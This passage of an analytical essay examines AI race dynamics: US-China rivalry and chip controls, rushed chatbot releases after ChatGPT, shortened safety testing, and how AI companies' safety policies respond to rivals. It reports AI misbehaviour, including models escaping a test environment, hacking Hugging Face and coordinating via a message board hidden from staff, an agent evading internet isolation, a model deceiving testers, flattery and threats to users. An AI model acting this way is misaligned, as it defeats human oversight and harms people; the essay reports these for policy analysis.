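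China's national AI plan of 2017 set the competitive goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mostly about getting industry, public services and consumers to use AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly describes China's strategy as built around applications, and predicts that China will be strongest there, helped by its advanced manufacturing.

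China's chip purchases may be the best evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence. The United States loosened its chip controls in late 2025, but China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to the commission that had called for a Manhattan Project. In November, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". A government trying to reach superintelligence within a few years would presumably buy every good chip it could. China instead seems willing to accept shortages now to build up its own chip industry. Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the most advanced models.

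Rendall and colleagues add that the rivalry has not yet reached the nuclear arms race's level of secrecy and technology controls, and that China does not obviously seem to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Their evidence about China covers only its public statements and actions. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

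American witnesses before Congress describe a much more aggressive competitor. Mahmood accuses Chinese companies and the Chinese Communist Party of an escalating campaign to steal American AI. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that Chinese companies use distillation to stay "right on our heels" despite having less computing power. If these accounts are right, China is determined not to fall far behind, but copying the leader is an unlikely strategy for reaching superintelligence first.

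The evidence therefore fits a long industrial rivalry better than a sprint, but that could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing, and American officials have said since 2024 that their country is racing. American actions have been less consistent than these statements. The United States has offered China better chips, which a government set on winning above all else would hardly have done.

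### Export controls as shield and weapon

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters see these controls as a way to protect the American lead without threatening anyone. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official, said in the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without them "we'd be in a much tighter race today". A wider lead should give the leader more time for safety, if it uses the time that way.

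To the Chinese government, the controls can look like an attempt to keep China poor and weak. The same chips run hospital software and military drones, so a ban meant to prevent an arms race also holds back the economy. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University, told the Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". China can be alarmed without misreading American intentions, because a United States that wanted only time to make AI safe would impose much the same controls as one that wanted permanent supremacy. This is Jervis's second condition.

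American statements make the worse interpretation of the controls more believable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI by controlling computing power, and describes a wider view in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first wins. If the president publicly expresses that view, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to make China lose.

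The policy has also changed too often to send a clear message. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major American technology company dared to suggest selling China the best AI hardware in March 2025, but within months the consensus was breaking down and the administration abruptly changed course. That July, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still calling for tougher enforcement. The most advanced chip China can now buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

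Even an offer to sell chips can arouse suspicion. Lohn suggests that fear of relying on the United States may help explain why China is not buying, and several reversals of US policy would give China reason for that fear. Export controls will stop being effective if China succeeds in making its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. The controls might therefore work for long enough to matter, but they also give China a stronger reason to end its dependence.

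### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two sides discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

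The Washington summit in September produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, the United States could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

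On November 20, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a principle that President Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024. The scope is uncertain, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations.

These agreements address the danger of an accidental war more than the race itself. None of the announced terms limits how fast either country develops AI or how much risk its companies may take. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement, which may have been possible because neither side had to give up any advantage in AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very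 difficult to take aggressive action together".

Small agreements could still matter in a trust dilemma, where each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. A working incident channel would give each government some experience of the other keeping its word. The tighter chip rules that the United States announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting may have reduced trust between the two governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

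## Pressure on AI companies to release after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, several other companies had chosen not to release similar technology of their own. A company that continued to hold back could now lose customers, staff and its standing as a leader in AI. These companies' responses are evidence of whether the threat of such losses makes companies less careful, although the dangers at first were falsehoods and insults, not a catastrophe.

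### Google's "code red"

Google had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. Its caution about releasing chatbots protected its profits as well as the public. Writing in the New York Times in December 2022, Grant and Metz described two reasons for that caution. Chatbots mix fact with fiction and sometimes produce hate speech, which could damage a brand Google had spent decades building. They could also reduce its revenue, more than 80% of which came from digital ads, because people who get a perfect answer have little reason to click on them.

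Holding back a chatbot could hurt a company even before ChatGPT. Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their chatbot, and founded a competitor called Character.AI. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back.

Once ChatGPT existed, Google could lose searches to chatbots whether or not it released one, so the threat to its ad business was no longer much of a reason to wait. Similarly, the cost of a catastrophe drops out of Tan's model when the rival is going to deploy anyway. Google's management declared a "code red", and one executive called the response make or break for the company's future. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products, but Grant and Metz do not say how many people moved from safety work or what work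 they left undone.

In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met several times with the company's founders about catching up with ChatGPT, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. The New York Times reported that an internal presentation also included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up ethics reviews. If the report is accurate, Google deliberately relaxed its standards in response to a rival.

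Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6. A promotional example contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing AI products, had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone and that she had told senior managers about the risks.

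### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing the day after Google announced Bard. Bing had only a small share of the search market, and Microsoft estimated that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion. Chief executive Satya Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

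Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions each, because the model tended to go wrong in long ones. Longer test conversations might have revealed this serious flaw before the release.

Microsoft had little search business to lose, while Google had a great deal. This contrast resembles the models in which a laggard takes more risks than a leader. Writing about OpenAI, Grant and Metz similarly noted that newer companies may be more willing to risk complaints for growth.

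Some of the pressure at Microsoft came before ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had cut a team working on AI ethics from about 30 people to seven in October 2022 and eliminated it the following March, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. After the first cut, a manager told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". The timing shows that Microsoft was hurrying to gain an advantage before any rival's success had threatened it.

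### Whether testing became shorter

OpenAI's reported testing times seem to have fallen steeply. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its testers only days, sometimes less than a week. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

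The six months included work to improve GPT-4 as well as to test it, while the later figures cover only evaluations, so they are not directly comparable. Bing's chatbot also ran on GPT-4 from its launch, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. Several news reports about the 2025 cuts, including *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), summarize the same Financial Times article, so they do not add independent evidence.

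That article is still stronger evidence than a single complaint because it drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who described fewer resources as well as less time, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. METR had about three weeks, rather than days, with OpenAI's o3 model that spring, though it described even this as a relatively short time. Some testers therefore probably had much less time than before, but nobody has published records showing whether total testing fell, or by how much.

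Companies also release models more often now. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. A company that tests ten models for three weeks each would miss such dangers before release, even though it spends more total time on testing than a company that tests one model for 26 weeks and finds them.

A company may also neglect a warning because users like the product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had released the update because users in a trial liked it, even though some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. That same month, the company revised its written safety policy, which now also takes account of what rivals do (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety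 framework*).

### Models released before their safety documents

Publication dates are easier to check than testing times. Leading companies usually publish a *system card* or *model card*, a document that describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. The table compares each model's release date with the date its card was published.

| Model | Company | Released | Safety document |
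|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Same day |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | About 12 weeks later |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2025 | About 3 weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | About 3 weeks later |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 6 weeks later |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Same day |

In 2024 and 2025, companies often published safety test results only after releasing a model, though this was not standard practice. Customers therefore used these models before outsiders could check the results, but the delay does not prove that a company skipped tests. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier.

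Some of these system cards contain evidence that companies care about more than speed. The card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic had invited the testing, and it trained the model further before releasing it.

The summer 2025 AI Safety Index graded seven companies on their planning to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five, including OpenAI, an F (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). The grades show how little the companies had prepared, but not whether they had prepared better before ChatGPT or whether competition was the cause.

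### What departing staff said

Several people who left these companies said that safety had become a lower priority. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* links this complaint to later reports of shorter testing. Leike also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, but he blamed the company's priorities rather than any particular rival.

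Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind chatbots, linked the change more directly to competition. After leaving Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of AI until Microsoft's chatbot challenged its main business. He then added that Google had acted very responsibly and that he had left to speak freely about AI's dangers. Together, these statements support the claim that Google sped up, but not that it became reckless.

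Departures are a biased sample of employees' views. People who are satisfied with a company's safety work rarely resign over it, and those who stay may have financial reasons to keep quiet.

### Reasons to hold back

A company can lose money by releasing a model too early as well as too late. Google's telescope error is an example, although the fall in its share price may have reflected fear of Microsoft as much as the error. Askell and colleagues point out that customers will avoid or pay less for an unsafe product if they can tell that it is unsafe. With AI they often cannot tell, just as airline passengers cannot judge the software that flies the plane. A company is therefore more likely to lose money over a chatbot that insults people than over one with a hidden flaw.

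Lawsuits can also make hidden flaws expensive. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had cut months of safety testing of GPT-4o to one week so that it could release the model before Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual conference, and it has said it did not cut corners. If courts make companies pay for such harm, a company could lose far more money than it gains by launching a week earlier.

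Some companies have held back finished models. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other publicly available models had narrowed. The explanation makes sense, because a release adds less to the race once rivals have similar products. It also shows how a rival's release can lead even a company acting on principle to stop holding back.

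In 2026, companies added to their safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company brought in four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI also now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But models have also become more dangerous, so the added safety work may not be keeping up with the risk.

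### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI evidently put too little effort into monitoring, but nothing it has published shows whether haste was the reason.

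On August 18, OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a continuing burden that a less careful rival could avoid.

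Several things made the pause easier to accept. OpenAI continued to work on products. It also already had a policy that required it to stop development if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, and on August 7 it had concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. The pause did not delay Astra for long, and customers were using it by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that cannot serve all its customers has less to lose by slowing its research, at least for a few weeks.

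OpenAI soon paused a second time, after an agent in training found a gap on September 20 in the system meant to keep it off the internet and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI later cut off internet access for all frontier training, and it now wants companies to document their safety measures before they continue any such training.

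Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 25-day delay could use up a large part of a lead. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't make every delay impossible, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose the race. OpenAI has been asking its rivals to slow down too, and Altman told employees in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with those rivals.

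Anthropic's delay is a different kind of test because no incident prompted it. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Google did the reverse in 2022. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, and the original race model predicts that a leader can be more cautious. The delay also did not affect the products Anthropic was already selling.

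### How much ordinary competition explains

A company may cut its testing even if it neither hates its rival nor fears a world in which the rival wins. Suppose that releasing an untested chatbot would cost a company an average of $64 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that each week of testing halves the remaining cost. The third week then saves $8 million, the fourth $4 million, the fifth $2 million and the sixth $1 million. If each week of waiting costs $1.5 million in lost sales, the company will test for five weeks. If a rival's success raises the cost of waiting to $6 million a week, the company will stop after three, and the expected cost of lawsuits and lost customers will rise from $2 million to $8 million.

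Commercial rivalry explains most of what happened in 2023. Google was protecting its search business, and Microsoft wanted part of it. Fear of losing sales to a rival counts as enmity, but neither company seems to have expected Bard or Bing's chatbot to cause a catastrophe. The chatbots' failures mostly embarrassed the companies. The early releases are therefore evidence that rivalry can make companies less careful, but not of how large a risk of catastrophe anyone would accept to avoid losing.

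The outcome also suggests that the companies overestimated how much being late would hurt them. Askell and colleagues had warned that the first company in a market does not always benefit, since later ones can learn from its research and mistakes. They also pointed out that AI development might be a perpetual race that nobody wins for good. Three years after Google's "code red", OpenAI declared one of its own because of strong competition from Google's Gemini 3. According to Goldman (2025), Altman promised in his memo that a new model would come out the following week, and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

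That second "code red" shows that competition for customers does not always push companies toward more dangerous AI. OpenAI delayed advertising and a personal assistant so it could focus on improving ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might even have to pause its pursuit of AGI. A company under immediate pressure to please users may have less time and computing power for the research that most worries safety experts, even as it releases products faster.

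By 2026, the companies themselves were describing dangers much closer to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. We could learn about OpenAI's enmity from its decision to resume training in October only if it had published how much risk it believed remained. Ordinary commercial motives are enough to explain the decision if OpenAI thought the remaining risk was negligible. If it thought the risk was substantial, lost sales alone would be a poor reason to accept it, and a more likely explanation would be fear of what a rival would do with the technology or distrust of that rival's precautions.

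Ordinary competition also does not explain why people who believed that AI might destroy humanity founded some of these companies in the first place.

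## What company missions and safety policies say about rivals

Several founders of today's leading AI companies wrote in emails and essays that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, and that the world would be worse off if a particular rival built it first. In their safety policies, the companies now use a version of this reasoning to decide how careful to be.

### "Someone other than Google"

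In May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI. OpenAI grew out of this exchange. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email, which became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

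Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Musk was more specific in a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is enmity rather than distrust. DeepMind could rule the world only if it kept control of its AI, so Musk was imagining a victory in which it did.

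The same fear soon divided OpenAI's founders. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry about a dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but did not want a company structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

The founders had also considered how to restrain themselves. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The proposal made no exception for when a rival was about to release something similar.

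OpenAI was meant to make the world safer from Google, and it began by competing with Google's DeepMind for scarce researchers. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired.

OpenAI later became the rival that others wanted to counter. Musk left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023, saying he wanted to create a third option besides Google and OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In the original race model, more teams usually mean more danger, so a founder who adds a team needs to make the others much safer to reduce the overall danger.

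In the second of his essays on pacing AI, Amodei writes that a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and show that responsible practices attract customers and staff. He claims that Anthropic does this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

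But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk depends on which effect is larger, and stories about recruits don't show which is. In the first essay, he also gives a reason closer to Altman's in 2015, that not building AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

These documents record what founders said, which may not include all their motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares. Someone who sincerely fears a rival's victory can also expect to become very rich by preventing it, and either motive would lead them to do the same thing.

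### Why careful developers hurry

The founders argue that somebody will build AGI, that they would build it more carefully than the others, and that they should therefore build it first. This argument requires only distrust of the others' precautions, not enmity.

Suppose that two companies would each run a 5% risk of catastrophe at a normal pace and a 15% risk if they hurried. A company that hurries always beats one that doesn't, and otherwise each has an even chance. Neither minds who wins, so each just wants the lowest possible risk. However, each believes that the other would run a 30% risk at any pace. The overall risk then looks like this to either company:

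| | Rival hurries | Rival keeps a normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Company hurries | 22.5% | 15% |
| Company keeps a normal pace | 30% | 17.5% |

Both companies care only about safety, and hurrying looks safer to each whatever the other does, so both hurry. If each is right about its own precautions and wrong about the other's, the true risk rises from 5% to 15%.

Both can be sincere, because a company knows its own intentions and sees its own safety work in detail, but sees a rival's mostly from outside. Employees who lose confidence in their company's approach to safety may also leave, as Jan Leike left OpenAI, while those who trust it stay. Over time, each company may come to consist mostly of people who think it is the careful one.

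In this example, the companies could end the race by learning that each is as careful as the other. Neither would then want to hurry first, because that would raise the risk from 5% to 15%. But this works only if enmity, e, is below about 0.21. Above that, each company would hurry even if it knew exactly how careful the other was. An outside evaluator could therefore calm rivals who distrust each other's safety work, but not rivals like Musk in 2016, who feared what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked.

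The first step of the argument, that somebody will build AGI anyway, is also open to challenge. It rules out the possibility that nobody does, and each company founded on this assumption makes it more likely to come true. Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible similarly rules out the possibility that neither the United States nor China builds AGI.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so winning the race carefully is not really an option. The plan's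 drawback is that a failed negotiation would use up part of the lead.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI suggested in the Charter that a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

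The two conditions correspond to the two motives for racing. OpenAI would have little reason for enmity toward a project that shared its values, and little reason to distrust one that took safety seriously. The Charter thus committed OpenAI to treating victory by a rival that met both conditions as no loss (an e of about 0), but made no commitment about other rivals.

Such a promise helps most when the company making it is a close second. In the original race model, when capabilities are public, a leader ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5. If the runner-up has credibly promised not to overtake, the leader can take every precaution, however small its lead.

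The promise had a weakness because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. A company whose founders believe they are more careful than their rivals can easily conclude that no rival is careful enough to qualify.

OpenAI dropped the promise from the principles it published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes only that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old promise in that it does not require the other efforts to share OpenAI's values. But Altman only expects this collaboration and does not commit OpenAI to it. He specifies no trigger, and OpenAI could collaborate on a safety problem while still competing.

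In *Their principles*, a critic describes the old clause as a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". Willison (2026), who traced OpenAI's wording about AGI the day after the new principles came out, suggests that the 2018 Charter was still on the company's website. OpenAI may therefore have set the promise aside without formally withdrawing it.

In the new document, Altman commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he does not explain this change. One possible reason is his warning, elsewhere in the text, against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Helping the leader finish first would concentrate power further, so on that view even a careful and well-meaning rival's victory is a loss. Another possible reason is that the promise had become harder to keep. OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory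 in 2018, but by 2026 it had investors and customers who would lose a great deal if it stopped competing.

### What a company may do if its rival is less careful

The Charter concerned a careful rival, whereas safety policies now deal with a competitor that does not take the precautions a company would like to take.

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons. When announcing the updated policy, *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and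 keep its own safeguards "more protective".

Under an earlier rule, OpenAI would have stopped racing if a careful rival was succeeding. Its current principles and policy do not include that rule, but they do allow that OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a careless rival's release. The two rules are compatible because they concern different rivals.

The clause may soon change. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the existing framework in September, when it rated its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

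Anthropic has made the larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and neither promise depended on what competitors did.

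In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic did drop that pledge, but replaced it with a conditional one. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

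What it does commit to depends on its competitors. The rules apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or which help to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
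- If competitors are close and all of them can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If competitors are close and at least one of them cannot make such a case, Anthropic does not commit to any delay.

Under another rule, Anthropic will try to match any competitor's safety measure that works much better than its own and costs no more, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

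The third situation is the most likely, because Anthropic's American competitors are so close behind that it would struggle to show that nobody else will soon have a comparable model. The second commitment lapses as soon as one close competitor is careless. In the race models, close rivals usually have the strongest reason to cut safety, so the policy requires least just when the pressure to cut safety is strongest. The question could arise soon, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the policy's own definition.

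Anthropic may still choose to pause, and in April it added a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so even when no commitment applied. If it goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly because rivals would impose much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain how this affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

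**Google DeepMind** is vaguer about whether it would relax its precautions if rivals did not adopt them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of version 3, quotes the company's description of safety as a "global public good" and its view that precautions are most effective when the whole industry adopts them. ConductAtlas similarly reports that the company expects the full benefit of its security measures only if others take them too. The company could cite these statements as a reason to relax its precautions if rivals do not adopt them, but the statements do not permit it to do so. In its February 2025 framework, the company went further and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other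 organizations adopted similar ones.

| Company | Words about other developers | Checks on their use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "we may adjust our requirements" | Public acknowledgment, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards still better than the rival's |
| Anthropic | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Published comparison with rivals, and approval by the board and the trust |
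| Google DeepMind | "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" | Mostly the company's own judgment |

The last entry is based on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment that finds limited outside accountability in the framework. The other two companies also make their own judgments, but they have promised to do so publicly.

### Whether the least careful company sets the standard

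Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem, meaning that each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. As in Tan's model, restraint achieves nothing if a rival will run the same risk anyway. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

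A second defense is that a company should not make promises it will not keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. The defense has some merit, because a promise broken under pressure misleads everyone who relied on it. But Anthropic gave up its promise before the pressure it feared had arrived, and competitors now have less reason to believe its next one. In a trust dilemma, that makes restraint harder for competitors as well.

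The main objection is that if every company has such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Suppose four companies would each keep the risk from their models to 2%, and a fifth releases a model with a 20% risk. A rule requiring them only to stay safer than the worst competitor would let the other four go to 19%. OpenAI's clause is stricter, because the company must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would add little to the overall risk. And if all the companies had the same clause and knew each other's safeguards, it could not start a downward spiral, because a company without the clause would have to weaken its safeguards first.

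Judging a company by how much it adds to the overall risk is a weak test when many companies apply it separately. If five companies each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total is about 9.6%. If one stopped, the total would fall only to about 7.8%. Each could therefore truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it, although together the five are responsible for all of it. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution is relatively small. An honest statement of the total would at least show governments the combined risk from these separate decisions.

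These clauses also require a company to judge how careful its rivals are, which raises the problem of the careful developer again. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company that underrates a rival's precautions may loosen its own. The rival, seeing this, then has grounds to do the same, which would make the first company's mistaken belief true.

A company that is permitted to relax its safety measures won't necessarily do so, and recent conduct has been stricter than the policies require. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, although its own rules probably did not require the delay, given how close its competitors are.

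The companies seem dissatisfied with deciding alone. On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. It proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits. If every company followed such a rule, none could cite a less careful rival as a reason to relax. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

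## Making defeat less costly

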